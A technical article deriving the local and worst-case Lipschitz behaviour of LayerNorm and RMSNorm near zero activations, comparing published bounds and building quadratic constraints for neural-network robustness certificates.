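# Sensitivity of LayerNorm and RMSNorm near zero activations

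## What normalization layers compute and what a certificate needs to know about them

LayerNorm and RMSNorm are operations inside neural networks that rescale a vector of numbers by dividing it by its own size. Large language models typically contain dozens of them. These models are transformers, which represent each token of text (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of activations, often thousands of entries long, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Rescaling keeps the entries in a steady range along the way, which makes training faster and more stable.

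When a vector is close to zero, the layer divides it by a number close to zero, so a tiny change in the vector can produce a large change in the output. This may never matter in everyday use, but anyone proving a limit on how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly must either account for small vectors or show that they never occur.

### The two formulas

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed LayerNorm as a way to shorten training. For a vector x with d entries whose mean is m, current versions compute

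LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m) / √(r² + ε) + β, with r² = [(x₁ − m)² + … + (x_d − m)²] / d.

The symbol ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication, and the gain γ and bias β are learned vectors. After the mean is subtracted, r is the root mean square (RMS) of the entries, a measure of their typical size, and ε (epsilon) is a small positive constant. The denominator, √(r² + ε), is the effective scale s(x).

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the rescaling did the useful work and that subtracting the mean did little. They dropped the subtraction:

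RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(r² + ε), with r² = (x₁² + … + x_d²) / d.

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports tests in which RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. When the entries of the input x average zero, the two layers give the same output apart from LayerNorm's bias.

The papers that introduced LayerNorm and RMSNorm do not include ε in their formulas. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, remark that every implementation they know of adds it for numerical stability. A typical value is 10⁻⁶, which *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives as an example. Theoretical papers still write the formula both with and without ε, so a theorem about "LayerNorm" may be about a version that is not used in practice.

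To see what ε does, take x = (1, 3, 3, 9), with every gain set to 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶. The squares sum to 100 and average 25, so r = 5. RMSNorm divides by a number that differs from 5 only in the seventh decimal place. The table gives the result for x and for the same vector scaled up or down.

| Input | r | s(x) | RMSNorm output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 3, 9) | 5 | 5.0000001 | (0.2000, 0.6000, 0.6000, 1.8000) |
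| (2, 6, 6, 18) | 10 | 10.00000005 | (0.2000, 0.6000, 0.6000, 1.8000) |
| (0.001, 0.003, 0.003, 0.009) | 0.005 | 0.005099 | (0.1961, 0.5883, 0.5883, 1.7650) |
| (0.002, 0.006, 0.006, 0.018) | 0.01 | 0.010050 | (0.1990, 0.5970, 0.5970, 1.7911) |
| (0.000001, 0.000003, 0.000003, 0.000009) | 0.000005 | 0.001000 | (0.0010, 0.0030, 0.0030, 0.0090) |

Doubling the original vector changes the output by less than two parts in a hundred million. Doubling the vector that is a thousand times smaller changes it by about 1.5 percent, because r² is now 0.000025 and an ε of 0.000001 is no longer negligible beside it. In the last row, ε is so much larger than r² that the denominator hardly depends on the vector. The layer multiplies its input by about a thousand, so doubling the input would double the output.

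LayerNorm subtracts the mean first and then follows the same pattern. The mean of (1, 3, 3, 9) is 4, which leaves (−3, −1, −1, 5) with r = 3, and the output is (−1, −0.333, −0.333, 1.667). For the vector a thousand times smaller, r² is 0.000009, and adding ε makes every output entry about 5 percent smaller, compared with 2 percent for RMSNorm. Subtracting the mean reduces the vector's size, so as the input shrinks, ε starts to affect LayerNorm at a larger input scale than RMSNorm.

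If ε were 0, the first two rows of the table would match exactly. RMSNorm with unit gain would then be a radial projection onto the sphere of radius √d, keeping only the direction of x. It would be undefined at the zero vector, which has no direction.

### What "near the origin" means for each layer

For RMSNorm, the dangerous inputs are those close to the zero vector. LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, so its dangerous inputs are those whose entries are nearly equal. These inputs lie close to the line of vectors whose entries are all equal, such as (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−20, −20, −20, −20). The r in LayerNorm's formula is the Euclidean distance from x to that line, divided by √d.

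LayerNorm can therefore be very sensitive to small changes even when the input vector is large. With unit gain and no bias, it sends (1000, 1000, 1000, 1000) to zero. If the entries shift by one part in a million, to (1000.001, 999.999, 1000.001, 999.999), the mean is still 1000, r is 0.001, s(x) is √0.000002 or about 0.0014, and the output is (0.707, −0.707, 0.707, −0.707). The same shift changes each entry of RMSNorm's output by only about 0.000001. Checking that activations are large is thus a sensible precaution for RMSNorm, but it doesn't help with LayerNorm, where one has to check their spread.

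Chiang and colleagues show that, before gain and bias, no entry of a LayerNorm output can exceed √d in absolute value, even with ε = 0. This is because r² is the average of the d entries' squared distances from the mean, so no single distance can exceed √d times r. But the output can change abruptly within this range. With ε = 0, LayerNorm maps the two-entry vector (δ, −δ) to (1, −1) for every positive δ and to (−1, 1) for every negative one, a jump at δ = 0. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes a construction that relies on this jump to compare two numbers. It subtracts them and uses LayerNorm to scale the difference, however small, to +1 or −1. An ε of 10⁻⁶ replaces the jump with a steep ramp, with the first output entry rising from −0.707 to 0.707 as δ goes from −0.001 to 0.001.

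### Where the layers sit in a transformer

A transformer block has two sublayers. Attention lets each token's vector draw on the vectors of other tokens, and the feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running sum that passes through the model the residual stream.

Normalization can go in two places. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set out both versions step by step. Writing N₁ and N₂ for the block's two normalization layers, x for its input, a for the intermediate result and y for its output, a pre-norm block computes

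a = x + Attention(N₁(x)), then y = a + FeedForward(N₂(a)),

and a post-norm block computes

a = N₁(x + Attention(x)), then y = N₂(a + FeedForward(a)).

A pre-norm model also applies one last normalization after its final block. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm. According to Yang and colleagues, pre-norm is now the standard because it trains more stably. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes one hybrid, Peri-LN, which normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer. The placement determines which vector the layer divides, so it also affects what one can prove.

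Every version of the layer normalizes each token separately. Emadi (2026) points out in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* that doubling one token's vector leaves the normalized vectors of all the others unchanged. If one token's vector is near zero, the layer is therefore sensitive at that token, whatever the average size of the vectors in the text.

### Certificates and the tools for computing them

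A certificate is a computed bound on a network's behaviour that provably holds for every input in a stated set. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) describe the usual procedure in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. The verifier chooses a set of inputs, such as all slight alterations of one image, and a safe set of outputs, such as all those that give the image its correct label. The exact set of outputs the network can produce from those inputs is too hard to compute, so the verifier computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set lies inside the safe set, the network is safe on those inputs. If part of it lies outside, the network may still be safe, because the bound may just be too loose.

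Many certificates rest on a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs in a stated set. For 3x the constant is 3. For x² it is 2 on the interval from −1 to 1, but there is none on the whole number line because the slope grows without bound. The Jacobian is the matrix of a function's partial derivatives at one point; for a function of a single number it is the slope, which is 2x for x². The norm of the Jacobian is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) call this norm the local Lipschitz constant in *How Smooth Is Attention?*. For a smooth function on an open convex set, the Lipschitz constant is the least upper bound of these local values.

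The Lipschitz constant can be used to guarantee that small input changes won't cause a failure. Suppose a toy network computes f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its Lipschitz constant is 6, and its output at x = 0.5 is 3. If an output below 2 counts as a failure, the margin is 1, so no change in x smaller than 1/6 can cause a failure.

The exact Lipschitz constant of a real network can't be computed in practice. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves it efficiently for every network. The paper also gives the simple rules that people use to bound the constant instead. The constant of two functions in a row is at most the product of their constants, and a residual connection x + f(x) has a constant of at most one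 plus that of f. The product rule always gives a valid bound, but often a very loose one. Because the constants multiply, a single layer with a large constant can greatly weaken the guarantee. For example, adding a layer with a constant of 1000 to the toy network shrinks the guaranteed margin from 1/6 to 1/6000.

Tighter methods replace each nonlinear layer with a simpler constraint that its inputs and outputs always satisfy. If the constraints have the right form, the analysis can skip its hardest part, which is tracking a set of inputs through successive nonlinearities. Any bound derived from the constraints alone holds for the real network, because the real network satisfies them all. The bound must also cover every other network that satisfies them, which can make it looser.

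A quadratic constraint is a quadratic inequality that every input-output pair of a component satisfies. For y = ReLU(x), one such inequality is y(y − x) ≤ 0, which holds exactly when y lies between 0 and x. This bounds the output but not how much it changes when the input changes. For example, a function that equals 0 below x = 1 and equals x from there on also satisfies the inequality, yet it jumps at x = 1. An incremental constraint bounds these changes by applying to differences. If u is the difference between two inputs and v is the difference between the corresponding outputs, then v(v − u) ≤ 0 means that the slope between any two points on the curve is between 0 and 1.

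Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, built a method called LipSDP on this idea, and the toy network is small enough to run it by hand. Let u now be the difference between two inputs of the whole network and v the difference between the two ReLU outputs. The ReLU receives a difference of 2u, so its constraint reads v(2u − v) ≥ 0. The output of the network changes by 3v. Now add 18 times the constraint to the quantity 9v² − 36u²:

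9v² − 36u² + 18v(2u − v) = −9(v − 2u)² ≤ 0.

The added term is never negative, so 9v² cannot exceed 36u², and the output changes by at most 6 times the input change. The argument relies only on the constraint, not on the formula for ReLU, so the bound holds for every function whose slope stays between 0 and 1.

The numbers 18 and 36 come from searching for the smallest number in place of 36 for which some nonnegative multiplier in place of 18 keeps the whole expression at or below zero. This search is a semidefinite program, meaning it minimizes a linear function of some unknowns while requiring that a quadratic expression, whose coefficients depend linearly on those unknowns, never changes sign. Standard software solves such problems to their global optimum, although the computation required grows quickly with the size of the network.

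This method suits ReLU and similar activations because they act on one entry at a time and their slopes have a modest bound that holds everywhere. In LayerNorm and RMSNorm, every output entry depends on every input entry through s(x), and the steepness depends on r, so no modest bound holds everywhere. Batch normalization avoids this problem after training because it then divides by stored constants. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) treats the trained layer as a fixed scaling and shift with a known Lipschitz constant.

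*Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) puts LayerNorm into the same form by replacing the variance in the denominator with its expected value over the inputs. This is reasonable for estimating typical uncertainty. A certificate cannot use this substitution, because its description of the layer must hold for every vector the layer might receive, and an average denominator is badly wrong for a vector near the origin.

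When ε is above zero, Emadi bounds LayerNorm's Lipschitz constant over all inputs by the largest gain divided by √ε, which is 1000 for unit gain and ε = 10⁻⁶. For most inputs this bound is far too pessimistic. Around (1, 3, 3, 9), for example, RMSNorm shrinks small changes at least fivefold. A bound close to the layer's actual behavior there holds only for inputs that stay away from the origin, so using it requires a proof that they do. Approaches to certifying these networks differ in what they let a certificate assume about a layer whose amplification depends on how small its input is.

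## The worst-case bound that epsilon provides

The simplest approach is to assume nothing about the input. Because ε is positive, the effective scale s(x) never falls below √ε, which caps how much RMSNorm or LayerNorm can amplify a change. The cap applies to every vector, including ones never seen in testing, and retraining the earlier layers doesn't affect it. A verifier can compute it from just ε and the largest gain, which both come with the model.

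*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) uses the cap because one of its proofs requires a Lipschitz constant that doesn't depend on input length, and LayerNorm's multiplier 1/s(x) is at most 1/√ε at every length. The proof treats the multiplier and the vector separately, so its constant also involves a limit on the vector's size. Differentiating the whole layer at once removes the need for that limit and shows how far an ordinary input is from the worst case.

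### How RMSNorm stretches a small change

Take RMSNorm with every gain equal to 1, so that the output is x/s with s² = r² + ε. Now add a small change h to x. To first order, r² changes by 2(x·h)/d, where x·h is the dot product of the two vectors, and s therefore changes by (x·h)/(ds). By the quotient rule, the output changes by

h/s − x(x·h)/(ds³).

The Jacobian is therefore

J(x) = (1/s)(I − xxᵀ/(ds²)).

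Here I is the identity matrix, and xxᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢxⱼ.

What happens to h depends on its direction. If h is perpendicular to x, the dot product is zero, the second term vanishes, and the output changes by h/s. If h points along x, so that h = tx for some small number t, then x·h = tdr² and the output changes by

(h/s)(1 − r²/s²) = hε/s³.

Normalization multiplies a change perpendicular to the vector by 1/s and a change parallel to it by ε/s³. The table gives both factors for ε = 10⁻⁵.

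| RMS of the input | Factor across the vector, 1/s | Factor along the vector, ε/s³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 8.7 |
| 0.001 | 302 | 274 |
| 0 | 316 | 316 |

When the input vector's RMS, r, is 1, lengthening the vector has almost no effect on the output because the layer divides out the extra length. A small change perpendicular to the vector passes through at its original size. As r shrinks, the layer scales perpendicular changes by a factor that grows roughly as 1/r until r is comparable with √ε, about 0.0032 here, and then levels off. The factor for changes along the vector starts far lower and approaches the factor for perpendicular changes as r nears zero.

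RMSNorm scales a small change perpendicular to the input vector by 1/s, and a small change along the vector by 1/s times ε/s², the fraction of s² that ε contributes. That fraction is at most 1, so 1/s is the largest scaling factor at any given point. Emadi derives the same ratio between the two factors for LayerNorm.

### One constant for every input

The Lipschitz constant over all inputs is the least upper bound of these local factors, which is 1/√ε for unit gain. Other gains lengthen a change by at most the largest absolute gain, max|γ|. RMSNorm's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most

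max|γ| / √ε.

At the zero vector, the Jacobian is exactly the gain divided by √ε, so a tiny change to the entry with the largest gain in magnitude reaches the upper bound of max|γ|/√ε. This bound is therefore the exact Lipschitz constant of RMSNorm over all inputs, and a smaller constant would require excluding some of them.

Subtracting the mean in LayerNorm removes the part of a change that is the same in every entry and leaves the rest alone, so it never makes the change longer. The bias doesn't affect differences between outputs. The same bound therefore holds for LayerNorm, as Emadi found, and when all the gains are equal, LayerNorm reaches it at any vector whose entries are all equal.

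With unequal gains, LayerNorm can fall short of the limit. For example, if only one gain is nonzero, subtracting the mean multiplies the constant by √(1 − 1/d). This factor is 0.707 for two entries, but only about 0.012 percent below 1 for 4,096 entries.

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the text either. Both layers process each token separately, so the Jacobian for a whole text is block-diagonal, with one block per token, and its norm is the largest norm among the blocks. Emadi uses this to apply single-token bounds to whole sequences.

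A verifier can sometimes get a tighter bound by combining the gain with the linear layer that follows. Suppose the gains are 3 and 1, and the next layer has norm 1 but its output depends only on the second entry. Multiplying the separate constants gives a bound of 3/√ε. Multiplying the next layer's matrix by the gains first gives 1/√ε, because the gain of 3 applies only to the first entry, which doesn't affect the output. The tighter bound still requires no assumption about the input.

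### What "the inverse of epsilon" means

For the standard formulas, with ε inside the square root, the worst-case sensitivity of these layers is 1/√ε, so ε = 10⁻⁶ gives 1,000. People sometimes describe it as 1/ε, which would give 1,000,000. The two are easy to confuse. For example, *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025), a paper on generative models, states that RMSNorm's denominator is at least ε, but its next step uses the stronger fact that the denominator is at least √ε.

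Some versions of the layer instead add a constant δ after taking the root and divide by r + δ. The factor across the vector is then 1/(r + δ) and the factor along it is δ/(r + δ)². Both equal 1/δ at zero, so the worst-case bound for these versions is the inverse of the constant itself.

| Value of the added constant | Worst case if added inside the root | Worst case if added outside the root |
|---|---|---|
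| 10⁻³ | 32 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 316 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

These figures are for unit gain. A verifier who reads 10⁻⁵ in a model's configuration also has to check in the code whether the layer adds it inside or outside the square root, because a wrong guess changes the worst-case bound by a factor of 316. Adding ε inside the root limits the worst case with much less effect on ordinary vectors. Matching the bound for ε = 10⁻⁵ with a constant δ outside the root would take δ = 0.0032, which would shrink the output by about 0.3 percent at an RMS of 1, compared with 0.0005 percent for the standard formula.

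With ε = 0, the layer's sensitivity has no finite bound. RMSNorm with unit gain then keeps only a vector's direction, so the outputs for a nonzero x and −x are 2√d apart however short x is. The ratio of output distance to input distance therefore grows without limit as x approaches zero, even if the zero vector is excluded. Luo and colleagues make the same point about LayerNorm, whose Jacobian grows without bound as the spread of the entries goes to zero.

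### Why published constants differ

Published bounds for a single normalization layer range from the exact constant to thousands of times that value. They differ partly because authors use different norms to measure the size of a change. The calculation above uses the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of a vector. Other authors use the ∞-norm, the largest absolute entry.

A constant for one norm doesn't carry over unchanged to the other. A vector with d entries can be up to √d times as long as its largest entry, so a Euclidean constant L guarantees only √d·L in the ∞-norm. The table compares the bounds at a width of 4,096, where G is the largest absolute gain. The last column compares each bound with its layer's exact constant, assuming equal gains.

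| Source | Norm | Bound | How much too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emadi | Euclidean | G/√ε | exact |
| Than | Euclidean | 1/√ε, without gain | exact |
| Nagler | Euclidean | 4 × gain / constant outside the root | 4 times |
| *Terminal Velocity Matching* | Euclidean | √2·d/√ε, implied by its bound on each entry | about 5,800 times |
| Kim and colleagues | ∞-norm | G(d² − 2)/(d√ε) | at least 64 times |
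| Ye and colleagues | ∞-norm | Gd/√ε | at least 64 times |

Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, writes LayerNorm's Jacobian as 1/s times the product of two matrices. One matrix subtracts the mean, and the other shrinks changes along the centered vector. Neither can lengthen a vector, so the Jacobian's norm is at most 1/s. The paper's main claim is that normalization reduces a network's Lipschitz constant, exponentially so when there are many layers, but this depends on the activations having a large variance. The smallest possible s is √ε, so when ε = 10⁻⁵ the same bound allows amplification by a factor of up to about 316.

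Than also covers group normalization, which splits the entries into groups and normalizes each one separately. The paper's bound is the sum of the groups' constants. The largest constant would be enough, because each group's output depends only on its own inputs. With 32 groups of equal constant, the published bound is therefore 32 times too large.

*Terminal Velocity Matching* shows that no squared entry of RMSNorm's Jacobian exceeds 2/ε. Summing this bound over all d² entries and taking the square root bounds the Jacobian's norm by √2·d/√ε. This bound is valid, but it allows every entry to be as large as possible at once, while in the actual Jacobian, large entries in the same row and column limit each other's size.

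*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) gives a LayerNorm bound in an appendix and describes it as loose. The proof bounds two parts of the Jacobian separately and adds the results. One part comes from subtracting the mean, and the other from the way the denominator changes with the input. The second part vanishes when all entries are equal, which is where 1/s reaches its maximum, so no input reaches both maxima and their sum is too large. The proof also uses a crude estimate for the second part, which introduces the factor of d. Converting the Euclidean constant gives a tighter bound of √d·G/√ε, or 64G/√ε at a width of 4,096.

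Kim and colleagues conjectured that their estimate could be much smaller. They rescale the centred vector so that its largest absolute entry is 1, then divide the sum of its absolute entries by the sum of its squared entries. They prove that this ratio is at most d − 2 and conjecture that its maximum is 2(d − 1)/d, which is always below 2. If the conjecture is true, LayerNorm's constant in the ∞-norm would stay below 4G/√ε at every width.

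The conjecture is false. One counterexample is a vector with 101 entries: one equal to 1, 55 equal to −0.1, and 45 equal to 0.1. The entries sum to zero, their absolute values sum to 11, and their squares sum to 2. The ratio is 5.5, whereas the conjectured maximum for this width is 1.98.

The same pattern shows that the true constant grows with width. With 4,097 entries, one equals 64√ε, 2,080 equal −√ε, and 2,016 equal √ε. For unit gain, the absolute values in the first row of the Jacobian add to about 12.7/√ε, and the ∞-norm of a matrix is at least any such row sum. The true constant at this width is therefore between about 12.7/√ε and 64/√ε, while Kim and colleagues' bound is about 4,097/√ε.

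Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, follow the same proof and round the result up to Gd/√ε. They then multiply this constant by the Euclidean norms of the weight matrices to bound a whole block of their model, LRFormer. Mixing norms can make a bound invalid. The normalization factors remain valid here because Gd/√ε is also larger than the Euclidean constant, but each of the block's two LayerNorms adds an unnecessary factor of d. At a width of 768, together they inflate the bound by a factor of about 590,000.

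*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) puts the constant outside the root. These networks are transformers that train on many simulated data sets and then predict labels for a new data set without further training. The paper's LayerNorm subtracts the mean, divides by the vector's Euclidean length plus a constant |γ₂|, and multiplies by a single gain γ₁. Its exact Lipschitz constant is |γ₁|/|γ₂|. The Euclidean length is √d times the RMS, so |γ₂| isn't directly comparable with the δ above.

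Nagler's lemma gives four times this bound. One factor of 2 comes from splitting the difference between two outputs into two terms and bounding each separately. The other comes from assuming that subtracting the mean can double the length of a change, when it can't lengthen it at all. The proof then applies the lemma to two LayerNorms in a row, which should give the square of |γ₁|/|γ₂|, but the published bound contains the ratio only once.

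Neither the factor of 4 nor the missing square affects Nagler's conclusion, which concerns how fast the influence of one training example fades as the data set grows. Any finite constant gives the same rate. Ye and colleagues likewise use the finite constant to show that their model is Lipschitz. A certificate depends on the constant's value, so a verifier who copies a constant from a paper written for another purpose may lose most of the guarantee.

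### From the constant to a certified radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Its margin on an input is the correct class's score minus the highest of the others. Suppose a change to the input moves the vector of scores by a Euclidean distance c. The most damaging split lowers the correct score by c/√2 and raises a rival by the same amount, which reduces the margin by √2·c. Luo and colleagues therefore give the certified radius, the size of input change below which the prediction can't switch, as

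margin / (√2·L),

where L is the classifier's Lipschitz constant. They credit the rule to earlier work by Tsuzuku and colleagues.

If a classifier applies RMSNorm with unit gain and ε = 10⁻⁵, then computes scores with a linear readout of norm 1, its Lipschitz constant is at most 316.2. With a margin of 1, the certified radius is 1/(1.414 × 316.2), or about 0.0022. At a width of 4,096, this is an RMS change of only 0.000035. The radius applies to the input of the normalization layer. If there are earlier layers, the bound for the whole network must also be multiplied by their Lipschitz constants.

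For some inputs this tiny radius is almost exact. Suppose the readout computes two scores by measuring the normalized vector along two perpendicular directions, and the input has length 0.002236 and points equally towards the first direction and away from the second. At a width of 4,096 its RMS is far below √ε, so the layer multiplies it by about 316. The scores are then 0.5 and −0.5, which gives a margin of 1. Moving the input to zero, a distance of 0.002236, makes the scores equal. The certified radius is within 0.01% of that distance, so no valid method could certify a noticeably larger radius for this input.

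An input with an RMS of 1 and the same margin gets the same radius, even though the layer barely amplifies anything there. If a verifier could also prove that the RMS stays close to 1, the radius at this width would be about 0.7, roughly 300 times larger.

ε also affects the certificate far more than ordinary outputs. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ cuts the radius to 0.0007, but changes the normalized vector at an RMS of 1 by less than one part in 200,000. Two models that behave almost identically in use can therefore have certificates that differ by a factor of more than three, and this factor compounds across several normalization layers. A small certified radius is therefore weak evidence that a model is fragile on its normal inputs.

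A designer could lower the constant by choosing a larger ε before training. With ε = 0.01, the constant falls to 10 and the radius rises to 0.07. The output shrinks by only 0.5 percent at an RMS of 1 but by 29 percent at an RMS of 0.1, so the size of this effect depends on how small the model's activations are. Raising ε in a finished model is riskier, because the later layers were trained on outputs produced with the smaller value. The margins may also change, so the verifier would have to measure them again.

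## Describing the layer's shape with quadratic constraints

A Lipschitz constant limits the size of the change in a layer's output but not its direction. A certificate that uses only the constant 1/√ε must therefore allow for a layer that reverses every input change and, when ε = 10⁻⁶, makes it a thousand times larger. RMSNorm with unit gain can't do this, because the dot product of the input change and the output change is never negative. Its output may move at right angles to the input change or stay still, but it never moves in the opposite direction. This matters most where a network combines a layer's output with its input, because whether the two changes add up or partly cancel depends on their directions.

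### Normalization as the gradient of a convex function

Write N for RMSNorm with unit gain, so that N(x) = x/s(x), and ‖x‖ for the Euclidean length of x. The function

Φ(x) = d·s(x) = d·√(‖x‖²/d + ε)

has the partial derivative d·(2xᵢ/d)/(2s(x)) = xᵢ/s(x) with respect to the entry xᵢ, so N is the gradient of Φ. With a single entry, Φ is √(x² + ε), a V with a rounded tip, and N is its slope, which climbs from almost −1 to almost 1 as x passes zero.

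Φ is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph. To see this, append a fixed coordinate √(dε) to x. The longer vector has length √(‖x‖² + dε) = √d·s(x), so Φ is √d times a length, and length is a convex function. In one dimension, convexity means that the slope never decreases. In several dimensions it means that the gradient is monotone:

(N(x) − N(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0 for all x and y.

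Researchers who study associative memories already use this property. An associative memory recovers a stored pattern by moving downhill on an energy function. *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020) writes radial projection as the gradient of the Euclidean length and notes that the projection's Jacobian vanishes along the vector being projected. *iMixer* (2023) attributes the corresponding formula for LayerNorm without ε to Tang and Kopp. In *Energy Transformer* (2023), Hoover, Liang and colleagues add ε and give the potential for the full LayerNorm formula, with one gain shared by all entries. Their model updates each token by following the energy's gradient with respect to the normalized token, and the energy is guaranteed to fall only if normalization never reverses a change.

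*NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that generate text from left to right, and covers RMSNorm as well as LayerNorm. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) presents the general construction, in which every layer of neurons is the gradient of some convex function. These papers use only the sign of the dot product, which determines whether the energy falls, but a certificate also requires its size.

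Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, derive a quadratic constraint for softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights summing to one. Softmax multiplies the scores by a constant λ, exponentiates them and divides by the total. Gao and Pavel show that it is the gradient of a convex function, the log-sum-exp, and that its Lipschitz constant is at most λ. They then apply the Baillon–Haddad theorem: if the gradient of a convex function has Lipschitz constant L, the dot product of the input change and the output change is at least 1/L times the squared length of the output change. This factor is 1/λ for softmax and √ε for RMSNorm, whose Lipschitz constant is 1/√ε.

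The likeness goes further. Gao and Pavel describe softmax as the solution of a maximization problem: it picks the weights with the largest dot product with the scores, plus a bonus for spreading the weights out. RMSNorm solves a similar problem. Among all vectors q of length at most √d, N(x) maximizes

q·x + √(dε)·√(d − ‖q‖²),

where the second term is a bonus for short vectors. Without that term the answer is the radial projection, a case that *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) also derives. As λ grows or ε shrinks, the bonus fades and the solution starts to jump: softmax jumps where two scores tie for the largest, and RMSNorm jumps at zero.

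One constant is good enough for softmax, since λ is often 1, but RMSNorm's worst-case constant describes the layer only for inputs near zero. A direct calculation gives a stronger inequality that includes the scales of the two inputs.

### A bound for each pair of inputs

Divide the two lengthened vectors by their scales:

p = (x, √(dε))/s(x) and q = (y, √(dε))/s(y).

Both p and q have length exactly √d. N is therefore part of an exact radial projection in d + 1 dimensions, even though ε stops it from being one in d dimensions. Because p·p = q·q = d,

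(p − q)·(s(x)p − s(y)q) = (s(x) + s(y))(d − p·q) = ½(s(x) + s(y))‖p − q‖².

The vectors s(x)p and s(y)q have the same last coordinate, so their difference is (x − y, 0) and the left side equals (N(x) − N(y))·(x − y). On the right, dropping the last coordinate of p − q leaves N(x) − N(y), which can't be longer than p − q. Hence

(N(x) − N(y))·(x − y) ≥ ½(s(x) + s(y))·‖N(x) − N(y)‖².

For example, if x = (70, 10), y = (1, 1) and ε is negligible, the RMS values are 50 and 1, and the outputs are (1.4, 0.2) and (1, 1). The input change is (69, 9) and the output change is (0.4, −0.8), so their dot product is 27.6 − 7.2 = 20.4. The right side is 25.5 × 0.8, which is also 20.4. The two sides agree exactly whenever ε is zero or the two inputs have the same RMS.

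A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so the inequality implies a two-point bound:

‖N(x) − N(y)‖ ≤ 2‖x − y‖ / (s(x) + s(y)).

With ε = 0 this is a known result about normalizing vectors. *Some results on the Dunkl–Williams constant* (Alonso and Martín, 2026) recounts its history. Dunkl and Williams proved that in any normed space, scaling two nonzero vectors x and y to length 1 leaves them at most 4‖x − y‖/(‖x‖ + ‖y‖) apart. Kirk and Smiley proved that the 4 can be replaced by 2 only in spaces whose length comes from a dot product. For example, the best constant is 9/4 in a plane where the points at distance 1 from the origin form a regular hexagon. RMSNorm divides by a Euclidean length, so the constant 2 applies as long as the certificate also measures changes in Euclidean length. The result doesn't carry over to a certificate in the ∞-norm, because the layer still divides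 by a Euclidean length.

The two-point bound can be much smaller than a bound based on the Jacobian. The usual Jacobian bound multiplies the distance between two inputs by the largest Jacobian norm on the straight line between them. For (1, 1) and (−1, −1), that line passes through zero, where the norm is 1/√ε. The two-point bound depends only on the endpoints and gives a factor of about 1, which is correct because N leaves both vectors almost unchanged. If every input has an RMS of at least r, the two-point factor is at most 1/√(r² + ε) for every pair, even when the line between them passes through smaller vectors.

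It also helps when only one of the two inputs is known. Since s(y) is at least √ε, every y satisfies

‖N(x) − N(y)‖ ≤ 2‖x − y‖ / (s(x) + √ε).

For the classifier with ε = 10⁻⁵, a readout of norm 1 and a margin of 1, the worst-case constant gives a certified radius of about 0.0022. For an input with an RMS of 1, the new factor is 1.994 instead of 316, and the radius rises to 0.35. The verifier must run the model once to find the size of the original input, but needs no assumption about the altered input.

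The factor of 2 is nearly tight in the worst case. With ε = 10⁻⁶, moving from (1, 1) to (−0.01, −0.01) changes each input entry by 1.01 and each output entry by about 1.995. Most certificates cover much smaller changes, for which the factor is usually about twice what it needs to be. This excess multiplies across layers and could reach 2⁶⁰ after 60 normalization layers in a row. A verifier who can show that the altered vectors also stay large avoids most of this excess.

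### The constraint in matrix form

Let u = x − y be the difference between two inputs and v = N(x) − N(y) the difference between their outputs. Fazlyab and colleagues give a standard incremental constraint for gradients of convex functions whose slopes lie between α and β:

−2αβ‖u‖² + 2(α + β)u·v − 2‖v‖² ≥ 0.

As a matrix acting on the stacked vector (u, v), this has the top row (−2αβI, (α + β)I) and the bottom row ((α + β)I, −2I). For RMSNorm over all inputs, α = 0 and β = 1/√ε, which leaves the rows (0, βI) and (βI, −2I). Dividing the inequality by 2 gives

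v·(βu − v) ≥ 0.

This constraint means that v lies in the ball that has the line segment from 0 to βu as a diameter. A Lipschitz constant alone places v in a ball around 0 with twice that radius, most of which the layer can't reach.

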